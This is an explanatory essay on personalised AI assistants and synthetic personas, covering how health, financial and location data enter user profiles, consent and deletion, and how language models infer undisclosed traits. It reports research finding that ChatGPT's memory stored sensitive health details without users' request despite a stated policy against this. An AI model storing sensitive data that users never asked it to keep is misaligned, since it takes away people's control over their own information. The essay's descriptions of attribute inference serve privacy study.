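# Synthetic user personas with health and financial data: privacy and misuse risks in personalised AI

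## What a synthetic user persona is and why sensitive attributes go into it

A synthetic user persona is a generated description of a person. It may include an age, a job, a household and some opinions, as well as a medical history or a bank balance. Developers of AI assistants use these descriptions to train and test products that adapt their answers to the individual user, and market researchers use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. The assistants also accumulate descriptions of their real users, which can look much the same. People in the field call all of these personas, so the term doesn't distinguish descriptions based on a living person from those that aren't, the distinction that matters most for privacy.

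*Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, traces the practice to the 2000s, when designers and marketers began to write personas for types of customer. They worked from surveys, interviews and ethnographic studies, which were expensive and reached few people. Social media later supplied behavioural data on a much larger scale, and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now write personas by the hundred thousand. The paper's definition covers profiles of both real users and "imaginary people", which a privacy analysis has to treat separately.

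### Four meanings of "persona"

A user profile is the set of facts and guesses that a system holds about one real user. The company that runs the assistant builds it to personalise answers. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to use what the user says in the prompt. For example, a user who asks for restaurants and mentions living in Wicker Park, Chicago, gets restaurants near Wicker Park. A developer can also store summaries of past conversations and add them to later prompts (the feature companies call memory), let the model look things up in the user's documents or transactions, or run separate models that predict the user's preferences from behaviour. None of these methods requires changing the underlying LLM, because the personal facts reach it as extra input alongside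 the question.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews a user's chats with ChatGPT and keeps an up-to-date picture of that user, who doesn't have to ask it to remember anything. The company's example is a diver who wants to know what to buy for automatic flash underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the diver has to work out which items are compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger based on the camera, housing and lights the diver owns. ChatGPT also has health and finance features, so the stored facts can include medical and financial details.

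A synthetic user persona describes an invented person, and researchers write them largely because they cannot publish real people's data. *PersonaBench* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants extract personal facts from private documents. No public collection of such documents existed, so the team, at the software company Salesforce, made one. They took one-line character sketches from a public dataset, attached random names, and had an LLM work out how three of the characters might know each other. The model then added more people connected to those three, filled in the details that depend on their relationships (colleagues have to work at the same company), and completed each profile with preferences and habits. From the finished profiles it wrote conversations, chats with an AI assistant and purchase histories that disclose the facts indirectly, mixed with small talk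 that discloses nothing. The assistant being tested sees only these documents, and its answers are checked against the profiles.

Much larger sets of personas exist for training as well as testing. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes Nemotron Personas, which combines attributes such as age, country, education and internet habits, and PersonaHub, which builds personas from web text. *DeepPersona* (2025) aims to create more detailed personas for personalisation and simulated surveys.

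Personas can be derived from real people's records. Batzner and colleagues explain that some researchers extract a character from the style and topics of real conversations. Others convert a row of survey data into a persona that imitates one respondent's choices. *Synthia* (2025) grounds its personas in social media data. Social scientists and market researchers can question such personas at scale instead of running a survey. The persona need not carry a name, but a real person supplied the record, and the risk to that person depends on how much of the record survives in the persona. One way to keep that amount small is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases.

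A digital twin is designed to imitate one particular real person. *PersonaTwin* (2025) builds more than 8,500 twins from demographic, behavioural and psychological data, and cites an earlier project that simulated the survey answers of 1,000 people from audio interviews. *AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes personalisation, where the model fits its answers to a user, from role-playing, where the model answers as a given persona. The same profile can support either. If a company holds a detailed profile of a customer and instructs a model to reply as that customer would, it has made a twin, possibly without the customer's knowledge. A more accurate twin reveals more about the person it imitates.

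Invented personas are the safest of the four, though not harmless. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use persona datasets for targeted manipulation or discriminatory profiling.

### Dana

Dana is an invented persona. She is 46, has type 1 diabetes, earns $48,000 a year, owes $14,000 on credit cards and lives in a small town. Because she isn't real, her debts can be published alongside her diagnosis. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a test of what assistants disclose from memory, uses a similar invented man with a $72,000 income and mild hypertension.

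Suppose Dana asks an assistant whether she can go a day without food to lose some weight. An answer for healthy adults would cover drinking water and expecting a headache. But Dana has diabetes, and her body makes little or no insulin, so she has to take it. Taking her usual doses without her usual meals could push her blood sugar dangerously low, and stopping insulin altogether is also dangerous. An assistant that took this into account would tell her not to start until her diabetes team has given her a plan for doses and glucose checks. Her location also matters if the nearest emergency department is an hour away.

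Then she asks whether to invest the $300 a month she has to spare. She should probably build a small cash reserve and then pay down her cards. If they charge 22% a year, the $14,000 costs her about $3,080 a year in interest, more than 6% of her income before tax, and no ordinary investment reliably earns 22%. A general answer that ignored this debt might recommend a diversified fund. Her diabetes also affects the advice, because she cannot postpone buying insulin and the reserve has to be large enough to cover it in a bad month.

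The central difficulty with personalised assistants is that the details that make an answer fit a person can also hurt them. A lender, an employer or a fraudster could use any of the facts in Dana's profile against her. Deleting her diabetes from the profile would keep a leak from revealing it, but the assistant could then give her the fasting advice meant for healthy adults.

Developers have reasons to want more sensitive data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) lists managing a chronic condition among the long-running goals that current user models serve poorly, because they track recent behaviour and lose the longer history. Sampson and Bogen expect developers to seek increasingly sensitive information as they personalise further. Test personas also need sensitive attributes, because a benchmark whose characters have only hobbies and favourite films cannot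 show whether an assistant takes a user's diabetes into account or mentions it to a landlord.

### Declared, observed and inferred data

Dana may not have told the assistant everything in her profile. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's former advisory body on data protection, group data by origin. People provide some of it directly, for instance in a questionnaire. Organisations observe some of it, such as the location that an app records. They derive or infer the rest, such as a credit score.

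If Dana types that she has type 1 diabetes, the diagnosis is declared data. Her phone's coordinates and the card balance that arrives when she links her bank account are observed data. If she asks several times in one month how long an opened vial of insulin keeps, and a model infers that she is rationing insulin because she is short of money, that inference is inferred data. It may be false, since she could be planning a camping trip.

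The Working Party describes inferences as "new" personal data, because the person did not supply them. Inferences are harder to contest than a typo in a form, because people may not know about them. Sampson and Bogen note that systems that model users from behaviour often compress what they find into long strings of numbers, which makes it hard to tell which characteristics they captured, let alone show them to the user. ChatGPT does show users a readable summary of its memory, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details the memory can draw on.

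Definitions differ even on the line between declared and observed data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, treats observed data as something people provide by using a service or device, although Dana would probably not say that she had provided her coordinates.

### Why the facts are more dangerous together

The plainest reason is identification. Suppose Dana's town has 4,000 residents, about 50 of them aged 46, and one person in 200 has type 1 diabetes. The expected number of 46-year-olds there with the condition is then 0.25, so anyone who finds one has very probably found the only one. A nameless record that gives Dana's town, age and diagnosis can therefore be linked to Dana, along with the debts it lists, even though none of those three facts would identify Dana alone.

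Combining facts can also reveal new ones. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party remarks that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. Another guest greets the priest warmly and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but a listener who hears both can work out who it is. A pharmacy receipt and a missed card payment could together reveal something about Dana that neither reveals alone, and software can combine such facts from far more sources than a party guest can.

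These details also give a dishonest lender leverage over Dana. The lender learns from her debt that she needs money, from her income how much she could repay, from her diagnosis that she has an expense she cannot put off, and from her address how few other lenders are nearby. The EDPB's *Retningslinjer 8/2020 vedrørende målretning mod brugere af sociale medier* (2021), its guidelines on targeting social media users, warn about combining data from different sources. Advertisers can use the combined data to hide offers of credit, housing or work from some groups, or to reach people with messages that exploit a weakness when they are most receptive.

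### Contextual integrity

If the same fact can help Dana in one place and harm her in another, labelling it "private" or "sensitive" does not settle who may have it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of contextual integrity around this problem. In her theory, whether an information flow respects or violates privacy depends on whether it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting. A full description of a flow has five parts, which Nissenbaum (2013) arranges as a sentence with blanks: a type of information about a subject passes from a sender to a recipient under certain terms, which she calls the transmission principle. Two flows of one fact about Dana show how this description works.

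| Part | At the clinic | In a loan enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | Dana | Her AI assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | A loan company |
| Type of information | Her diabetes | Her diabetes |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Without her knowledge |

Both flows carry the same information about the same person, but only the first is acceptable. Norms also limit what a legitimate recipient may ask. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share one's physical condition but not one's salary. Consent is only one of the terms on which information can be shared. Others that Nissenbaum lists include reciprocity, sale and legal requirement. She criticises the "notice and choice" approach of websites and apps because it allows any practice as long as users are notified and can refuse.

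She also objects to the idea of trading privacy for utility, because it implies that privacy means stopping information. Under her theory, a useful flow of information involves no loss of privacy if it is appropriate. This eases Dana's predicament. Her assistant can use her diabetes to work out the size of her cash reserve and tell her the result, but it should not mention the diabetes in a message to the loan company.

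The theory cannot supply a ready-made norm for the assistant itself. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out a procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. The analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow by its five parts, finds the norms that apply, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the analyst has to weigh the interests and power of those affected, wider moral and political principles, and the purposes of the setting. An assistant that discusses both insulin and card debt looks like a case that no norm covers. People have long-standing and fairly firm expectations of doctors and banks, but few of a product that does some of the work of both. The purposes of the setting may be the best guide. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear disclosure lie to their doctors or stay away, which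 damages the health care that confidentiality exists to support. Likewise, if Dana distrusts her assistant, she will leave out her diabetes and get the wrong answer about fasting.

Nissenbaum concedes two weaknesses that bear on user profiles. The first is that the five parts describe how information moves, so they miss changes in how a company uses information it already holds, such as starting to choose advertisements based on Dana's diagnosis. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth part, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The second is that norms apply to information with a meaning, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and raw GPS coordinates do not yet have one. No norm about medical information covers the readings from Dana's phone until someone works out that they match the location of a diabetes clinic.

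## How health, financial and location data are collected, and what users agree to

Facts about Dana can enter a profile by three routes. She can connect a source that already holds them, such as her bank account or hospital records. She can mention them in a chat, and the assistant can keep them in memory. Her phone, internet connection and purchases can show where she is. The same fact often arrives by more than one route, and the companies apply different rules depending on the route.

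### Connected accounts

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting users in the United States connect their accounts directly to the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT gained a finance feature in May and a health feature in July, and Claude gained a finance feature in November. Google's Gemini can also analyse spending, through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*.

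ChatGPT's health feature takes in medical records and data from Apple Health, the iPhone's store of readings from phones, watches and fitness apps. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then consider information such as medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity. The records can come from US hospital systems, One Medical (a chain of primary care clinics) or Function Health (which sells lab tests). After connecting, users review their conditions and medications, remove what no longer applies and add what is missing, including family health history. Any adult in the US with a ChatGPT account can use the feature, even on the free plan.

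An earlier test version kept health in a separate section of ChatGPT, but more than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place outside it, because health questions came up during other tasks, such as planning meals. OpenAI therefore lets ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation if the user permits it. If Dana asks for a dinner recipe, ChatGPT can take her diabetes into account. But the separate section also worked like a setting in Nissenbaum's sense, since anyone who opened it knew that the conversation was about health. In an ordinary chat, only a permission prompt marks that boundary. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses the connected data. Dana can approve a single use or choose "always allow", which stops the prompts until she changes her choice.

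OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the finance feature as a preview for Pro subscribers. Free users now have it too, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or move money. Users sign in and select accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. They can separately authorise Experian, a credit bureau, to supply their credit report and score. This authorisation is ongoing, so Experian sends a new report every month, along with alerts about events such as a new loan enquiry or a new address.

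Claude reads less financial data. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) lists the bank's name, balances, credit limits, up to two years of transactions, and each account's name, type and last four digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), citing Anthropic's help pages, reports that users can link as many as 16 banks and that Claude cannot see investment holdings, interest rates or account terms. Claude can sometimes infer this missing information from the data it does see. If Dana's statement shows a $14,000 balance and a monthly interest charge of about $257, Claude can work out that her card charges about 22% a year.

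| | Health in ChatGPT | Finances in ChatGPT | Claude Personal Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Medical records (conditions, medications, lab results, visits) and Apple Health data (sleep, activity, workouts) | Balances, transactions, investments and debts; credit report and score if the user adds Experian | Bank and account names, last four digits, balances, credit limits, up to 24 months of transactions |
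| Intermediary | OpenAI names none for medical records | Plaid for accounts, Experian for credit | Plaid |
| Permission | User connects each source; ChatGPT then asks before using the data, unless the user picks "always allow" | User signs in through Plaid and picks accounts; a separate Experian form covers credit | User signs in through Plaid and approves read-only access to chosen accounts |
| Training | None on connected data or on chats that use it | Follows the user's general ChatGPT setting | None on chats in the finance hub; the user's privacy settings apply elsewhere |
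| Advertising | No ad targeting with connected data or with chats that use it | Launch post and help page give no rule | No ads or sponsored recommendations |
| After disconnecting | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; past chats stay | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; past chats stay, and memories need separate deletion | Claude loses access; launch post gives no deletion period |

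The two ChatGPT features differ most on training. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on connected health data, or on conversations that use it, even if the user's general setting allows training. It can train on conversations about connected bank accounts if that setting allows it.

This matters for health as well as money, because bank records contain a good deal of health information. The same diagnosis can be protected differently depending on how it reaches ChatGPT, though it is equally sensitive in each case. Suppose Dana connects her checking account to ChatGPT but not her medical records. Her transactions include a monthly payment to a pharmacy, a charge from a diabetes clinic and an order from a company that makes glucose sensors. The finance rules apply to this evidence of her diabetes. If she had connected her hospital records instead, the stricter health rules would have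 covered the diagnosis. If she had just typed it into a chat, her general setting would have applied.

Anthropic does not train on chats inside the Personal Finance hub, the part of Claude built for the feature. But a user who pastes a bank statement into a regular chat has only their own privacy settings to rely on, which Ehsan (2026) calls a gap in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that when users allow training on those chats, the company separates the chats from identifiers such as an email address before any review, limits access to a small number of staff, and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Removing Dana's email address would do little by itself to hide her identity if the chat still gave her town, age and diagnosis, so the filtering would have to catch those too.

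### Memory

The companies also made opposite choices about what to carry over from these conversations. According to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used linked accounts, and not to search that chat later. Era has a reason to highlight this because it promotes shared memory as a feature of its rival product, though it attributes the statement to Anthropic.

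ChatGPT has a dedicated store of "financial memories", such as that a user is saving for a car or owes money to their parents, to use OpenAI's examples. For health, OpenAI says that ChatGPT can create memories from Health conversations but not directly from connected records. This distinction may make little difference in practice, because if Dana asks ChatGPT to explain her latest blood sugar result, the conversation contains the result and a memory of it may too. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether a later chat that draws on such a memory is also exempt from use in training.

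Evidence on what ChatGPT remembers about ordinary users predates both features. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They described themselves as regular ChatGPT users, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They obtained their ChatGPT histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated the files. Nearly three quarters were men, about two thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the US.

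The files record each time ChatGPT called its internal memory tool, so the researchers could match a stored memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues calculated this figure by searching the messages that triggered the memories for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", which they found in only 84 cases. This method would miss requests worded differently, and the terms they list are English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The share of memories that users requested is therefore probably higher than 4%. But even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would have saved almost nine in ten memories without a request.

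The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories by the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special category data. It labelled 28% of memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. Health was the most common special category, and ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants, or roughly 23 people. That percentage must refer to the 65 people with memories, because the paper also reports personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of all 80 would be about 73 people.

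These numbers are rough. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 English-language memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. Low agreement is a particular problem for a rare category. If 7% of memories contain special category data, a labeller that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time, and a fairly small number of false positives could double the count. The 74% is an average across the two categories, so GPT-4o may have done better on the rare one. Still, I would not treat 7% as reliably different from 4% or 10%.

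The 28% figure is probably too low for a different reason. The GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, so almost everything in a memory attached to someone's account should qualify, including a note that the user likes a certain band. GPT-4o seems to have flagged more obvious markers, since most of what it found was names and details of economic, social or cultural identity.

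ChatGPT almost certainly stored some health information, because the paper quotes examples, including an Italian user's rheumatoid arthritis. OpenAI told users in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless they asked. Dash and colleagues see a gap between this policy and practice, and a rough calculation supports them. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7 per cent) contained special category data. Even if all 84 explicit requests to remember something had concerned such data, about 60 of those memories would have been unrequested. Users may still welcome some unrequested memories. Dana, for example, would probably want the assistant to remember her diabetes, and we can't tell from the donated files how many participants would have objected.

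Legal categories also miss much of what people would consider private. The researchers had GPT-4o look for mental states as well, such as wishes, plans, emotions and beliefs, and it found them in 52% of memories. It agreed with the human annotators 93% of the time on this task. Most of these memories concerned something the user wanted. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that the user relied on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. A lender or a seller of dubious remedies could exploit the second of these.

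The memories were mostly accurate. GPT-4o compared them with each user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some ratings were low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 84%, from an easier test of how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history.

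ChatGPT's memory has changed since Dash and colleagues studied it. In the version they studied, a particular message triggered each entry, but the background process that OpenAI describes in *Dreaming* needs no such trigger. The 96% figure therefore describes an older design, and explicit requests presumably matter even less now. It is harder to say whether the new process stores more sensitive information. When the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and applied them to many more messages, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. However, they had first removed most of the messages that contained no personal data, which could explain the increase.

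### Location

The lists of data that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for these features don't include location, but an assistant can get it in other ways. Any online service receives the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and can usually estimate a city or region from it. A phone app can request GPS coordinates, but iPhones and Android phones require the user's permission and let the user share an approximate position instead. People also often say where they are, like the user who wanted restaurants near Wicker Park.

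Connected accounts also reveal location, though less obviously. Card transactions usually include the shop's name and often the town. Hospital records show which hospital a person attends, and the Experian connection can reveal a new address. Even if Dana refused the phone's location prompt, connecting her checking account could hand over two years of evidence about where she shops, fills up her car and collects her insulin. This evidence is less precise than GPS and arrives later, so it would reveal her town but not her current position.

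A location prompt is in one respect a better form of consent than a bank connection, because users can see that they are being asked to share their location. Bank transactions can also reveal where someone has been, but a person who links an account to get help with a budget has no particular reason to think about that.

### The companies' case

OpenAI and Anthropic defend these features as optional, controlled by users and useful. Each claim has some support. ChatGPT answers health questions whether or not users connect any data sources. Users choose which sources to connect and can disconnect them. People were bringing health and money questions to chatbots anyway. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week with health questions and more than 200 million a month with questions about money.

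The last point seems to me the most persuasive, because it changes the comparison.

Many of these users would otherwise paste lab results into ordinary chats, where OpenAI's training exemption for connected health data doesn't apply. Some might hand over their bank passwords, though Keverenge reports that Bank of America recently warned its customers not to share them with AI assistants. When users connect their accounts through Plaid, Claude never sees the password. For someone who is going to discuss their finances with a chatbot anyway, the official connection is probably safer.

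The evidence of usefulness is weaker. OpenAI shows ChatGPT answering one request, for a plan to save a little more, with and without connected accounts. Without the accounts, ChatGPT gives generic tips, while with them it uses the user's actual spending to give a plan to save about $705 a month. The second answer is more specific, but its arithmetic is wrong. The user spent about $1,620 on dining between February 1 and May 9, or roughly $500 a month. The plan proposes a cap of $450 and counts $200 in monthly savings, when the cap would save about $50. The figures for shopping and transport have the same problem.

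OpenAI also built a benchmark with more than 50 finance professionals, on which the feature's default model scored 79 out of 100. The published scores compare models with one another, but not answers with and without access to a user's accounts, so Dana can't use them to judge what she would gain by connecting hers.

### Whether the consent is informed, specific and revocable

A careful reader can learn from the companies' pages what the features read and, for the most part, what happens to that data. But to predict how a single fact would be treated, Dana would have to know that pharmacy charges come under the finance rules, that typed health details follow her general setting, and that a chat can leave a memory behind. Neither of OpenAI's finance pages gives a rule on advertising. She couldn't rely on ChatGPT's memory summary either, since it can be incomplete. And agreeing to share a list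 of transactions is not the same as agreeing to everything a model might infer from it.

Nearly two thirds of the US users who linked accounts to AI assistants through Plaid had never used a personal finance app that runs on Plaid, according to Plaid data reported by Ehsan. Some may have used other finance apps, but for many this may be the first time they have let software see their bank account.

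How specific the consent is depends heavily on the settings. ChatGPT's default health prompt makes consent specific by tying permission to a question the user has just asked. "Always allow" removes that link. Dana might choose it while discussing insulin and have forgotten it by the time she asks for help with a job application. OpenAI applies a further check when ChatGPT would pass health information to another connected service, and may ask the user to confirm a sensitive action. That check doesn't restrict ChatGPT's use of the data in its own answers. Asking every time also has a drawback, since people who see the same prompt every day tend to stop reading it. A permission that expired after a month, or that covered only conversations about food and exercise, would be a compromise.

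OpenAI's help page doesn't mention asking users before each use of their financial data. Once Dana has connected an account, ChatGPT can use it whenever a question relates to it. The data may also be used for more purposes over time. OpenAI wants users to be able to get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT, through the financial software company Intuit. A user who connected an account to track grocery spending did not obviously agree to that, and OpenAI could reasonably ask for consent again.

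Disconnecting an account stops future access but does not erase everything already shared. Suppose Dana connects her bank account to ChatGPT in January, discusses her debt in six chats and disconnects in June. Within 30 days, OpenAI deletes the synced transactions and Plaid deletes the data associated with that connection, though Plaid may keep some where the law permits or requires. The six chats still contain her balances, and a financial memory may still record that she is paying off $14,000. Experian data is the only case in which OpenAI explicitly says that memories survive disconnection. However, financial memories have their own delete control, and nothing on OpenAI's page suggests that disconnecting a bank clears them.

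So Dana has to delete the chats, then the memories, and she has to know that both exist. If she has used Plaid with other apps, those connections continue. She can view them and delete her data on Plaid's website, but some of Plaid's newest products may require a request form or an email instead. If her settings allowed training, OpenAI may already have trained a model on the chats, and deleting them doesn't remove their influence from a finished model. Anthropic says that unlinking an account from Claude ends access to its data, but that statement doesn't specify what happens to figures already quoted in a chat.

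Companies could fix much of this with a single control that disconnects a data source and offers to delete every chat and memory that used it. This seems feasible for ChatGPT at least, since it already cites the financial data behind some of its answers.

Other people described in the data have none of these controls. The health feature invites users to add their family's medical history, and OpenAI's examples of financial memories include a loan from the user's parents and rent split with a partner. If Dana records that her mother had breast cancer, her mother sees no prompt and cannot view or delete the entry. Leaving out her mother's name barely helps, because the account identifies Dana and therefore her mother.

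Few people object when doctors record family histories without asking the relatives, because the doctor needs the information to treat the patient and must keep it confidential. Since the practice is accepted without the relatives' consent, the lack of consent doesn't by itself make it wrong to enter the same information in ChatGPT. The harder problem is that the doctor's restrictions may not apply there. A clinic uses the mother's cancer history to plan Dana's screening and keeps it in Dana's file. An assistant with "always allow" switched on can use it in any conversation where the software classifies it as relevant, and her mother has no say in that.

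## How models infer traits that users did not disclose

Dana decides what she types and which accounts she connects, but a model can infer other facts about her from what she supplies, which is called attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of it in large language models. In its opening example, someone complains on an online forum about always getting stuck waiting for a hook turn at a bad intersection on their way to work. The comment doesn't name a city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly placed the writer there.

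### From clues to a guess

GPT-4 needed a clue from the text and background knowledge about Australian traffic, which it had learned in training. Most clues are weaker than this one, so a model has to combine several to make a useful guess. Purchases and places can also be clues.

Suppose Dana has type 1 diabetes but has never mentioned it. About one person in 200 has the condition, so a model would initially give it a low probability. Then she asks how much carbohydrate is in a bowl of noodle soup and, a week later, whether a medicine that has to stay cold will survive a day in a parked car. Her phone's location also shows a visit to the same medical building every three months. Each clue multiplies the odds that she has type 1 diabetes by how much more likely the clue is to come from someone with the condition than from someone without it.

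| Clue | Multiplier | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Carbohydrate question | 20 | 20 to 199 | 9% |
| Cold medicine question | 10 | 200 to 199 | 50% |
| Visits every three months | 5 | 1,000 to 199 | 83% |

The visits alone would have raised the probability only to about 2.5%. After the two questions, they take it from 50% to 83%.

This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, which isn't quite true. A person who injects insulin for type 2 diabetes would leave all three clues, and so might the parent of a diabetic child, so the true probability is lower than 83%. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and a confident answer doesn't show that it accounts for the possibility that the user is a parent. A single message can contain enough clues for a guess, and *InferPriv* (2026) tests what can be inferred about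 a writer from an outgoing message alone.

People can infer undisclosed traits from what someone writes, but language models can do it much faster. Staab and colleagues read the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, which took about 112 hours. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best model matched their labels 85% of the time with its first guess and 95% with three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling and in a fraction of the time.

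The researchers created the answer key from their own reading of the Reddit users' text rather than from answers the users supplied. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human who had found something in the text, and is weak evidence of how models perform on profiles where there was nothing to find. The researchers also chose forums likely to contain personal details, yet they could assign only 53 income labels, compared with 251 for location.

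The anonymisation result in "Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" has held up better than the paper's headline accuracy figure. After tools stripped personal information from Reddit comments, the models could still infer many attributes from regional phrases and context. For example, a filter that deletes city names would leave in "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. An outsider might use the inferred traits to identify the writer, but an assistant's provider can usually link them to an existing account.

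Researchers have paid this problem little attention. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences. Only 5.8% dealt with attribute inference, while 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data.

### What remains in a sanitised chat history

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) could check a model's guesses more reliably, because their participants reported their own details. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to remove messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read the remaining messages in chronological order and guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket, starting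 with the first 5% of the history and adding 5% at a time.

| Share of history read | Country correct | Gender correct | Age bracket correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always naming the largest group) | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| First 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| First 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| First 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| All | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Llama could guess a user's gender about as well from the first 5% of their chats as from all of them. But 66% of the participants were men, so Llama was only ten percentage points more accurate than a program that always answered "man".

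Zaman and Garimella mainly report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's guesses about a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. With the full history, Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A conventional classifier that they trained on the users' word choice, style and topics scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. Llama was far better at country and hardly better at age, though it needed no training examples from these users.

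The country result is less alarming than it looks, partly because the language a user writes in can hint at their country. Brazilians write in Portuguese, for example, and no filter of this kind removes that clue. The paper also does not make clear whether the researchers removed place names from the text before Llama guessed users' countries. If the names stayed in, some users had in effect told the model where they lived.

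The evidence on income and religion comes from 212 of the Indian participants, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. From their ChatGPT logs, Llama scored 0.71 for religion and 0.56 for income in four brackets. It scored 0.75 and 0.62 from Google searches, and 0.83 for religion from YouTube searches. The ChatGPT score for religion may mean very little, because roughly 80% of Indians are Hindu, and answering "Hindu" every time in a sample with that make-up would also score 0.71. YouTube searches do seem to reveal more about religion, since people look up prayers and rituals by name.

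Income was harder to infer from searches because people at every income level search for similar things. High earners look up bus routes and homework help, while students look up expensive goods and professional certificates. Llama tended to place well-off users in a middle income bracket and some poorer users in one that was too high.

### Expected exposure in mental health conversations

The most detailed figures on health come from simulated conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey. Claude played each person and was told to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 read each conversation and, for each of 21 attributes, made up to three guesses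 if it found evidence.

On average it made guesses about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. To compare attributes, the researchers calculated expected exposure:

expected exposure = disclosure rate × inference accuracy

The disclosure rate is the share of conversations in which the model found enough evidence to guess an attribute, whether or not the user had stated it. Multiplying this rate by the accuracy of the model's first guesses gives expected exposure, which is the share of all conversations in which the first guess was right. For mental health conditions, the model guessed in 234 of the 240 conversations (97.5%) and its first guess was right in 222 of those (94.9%), so expected exposure was 0.925 (222 of 240).

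| Attribute | Disclosure rate | First guess correct | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 94.9% | 0.925 |
| Currently in counselling | 94.2% | 88.9% | 0.838 |
| Age | 47.1% | 86.7% | 0.408 |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 64.8% | 0.292 |
| Current medications | 5.0% | 83.3% | 0.042 |
| Income relative to the poverty line | 3.3% | 37.5% | 0.013 |

The model guessed income in only eight conversations and was right in three. Eight guesses are too few to establish an accuracy rate, but the Reddit labels and the Indian searches also suggest that income is hard to infer from text.

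The topic of the conversation explains much of the contrast. Someone who opens a chat about feeling low gives evidence about their mental health and has little reason to discuss their salary. The model guessed at physical health conditions in only one conversation. If Dana asked about insulin and credit cards, her diabetes and her debts would presumably be among the easiest things to infer.

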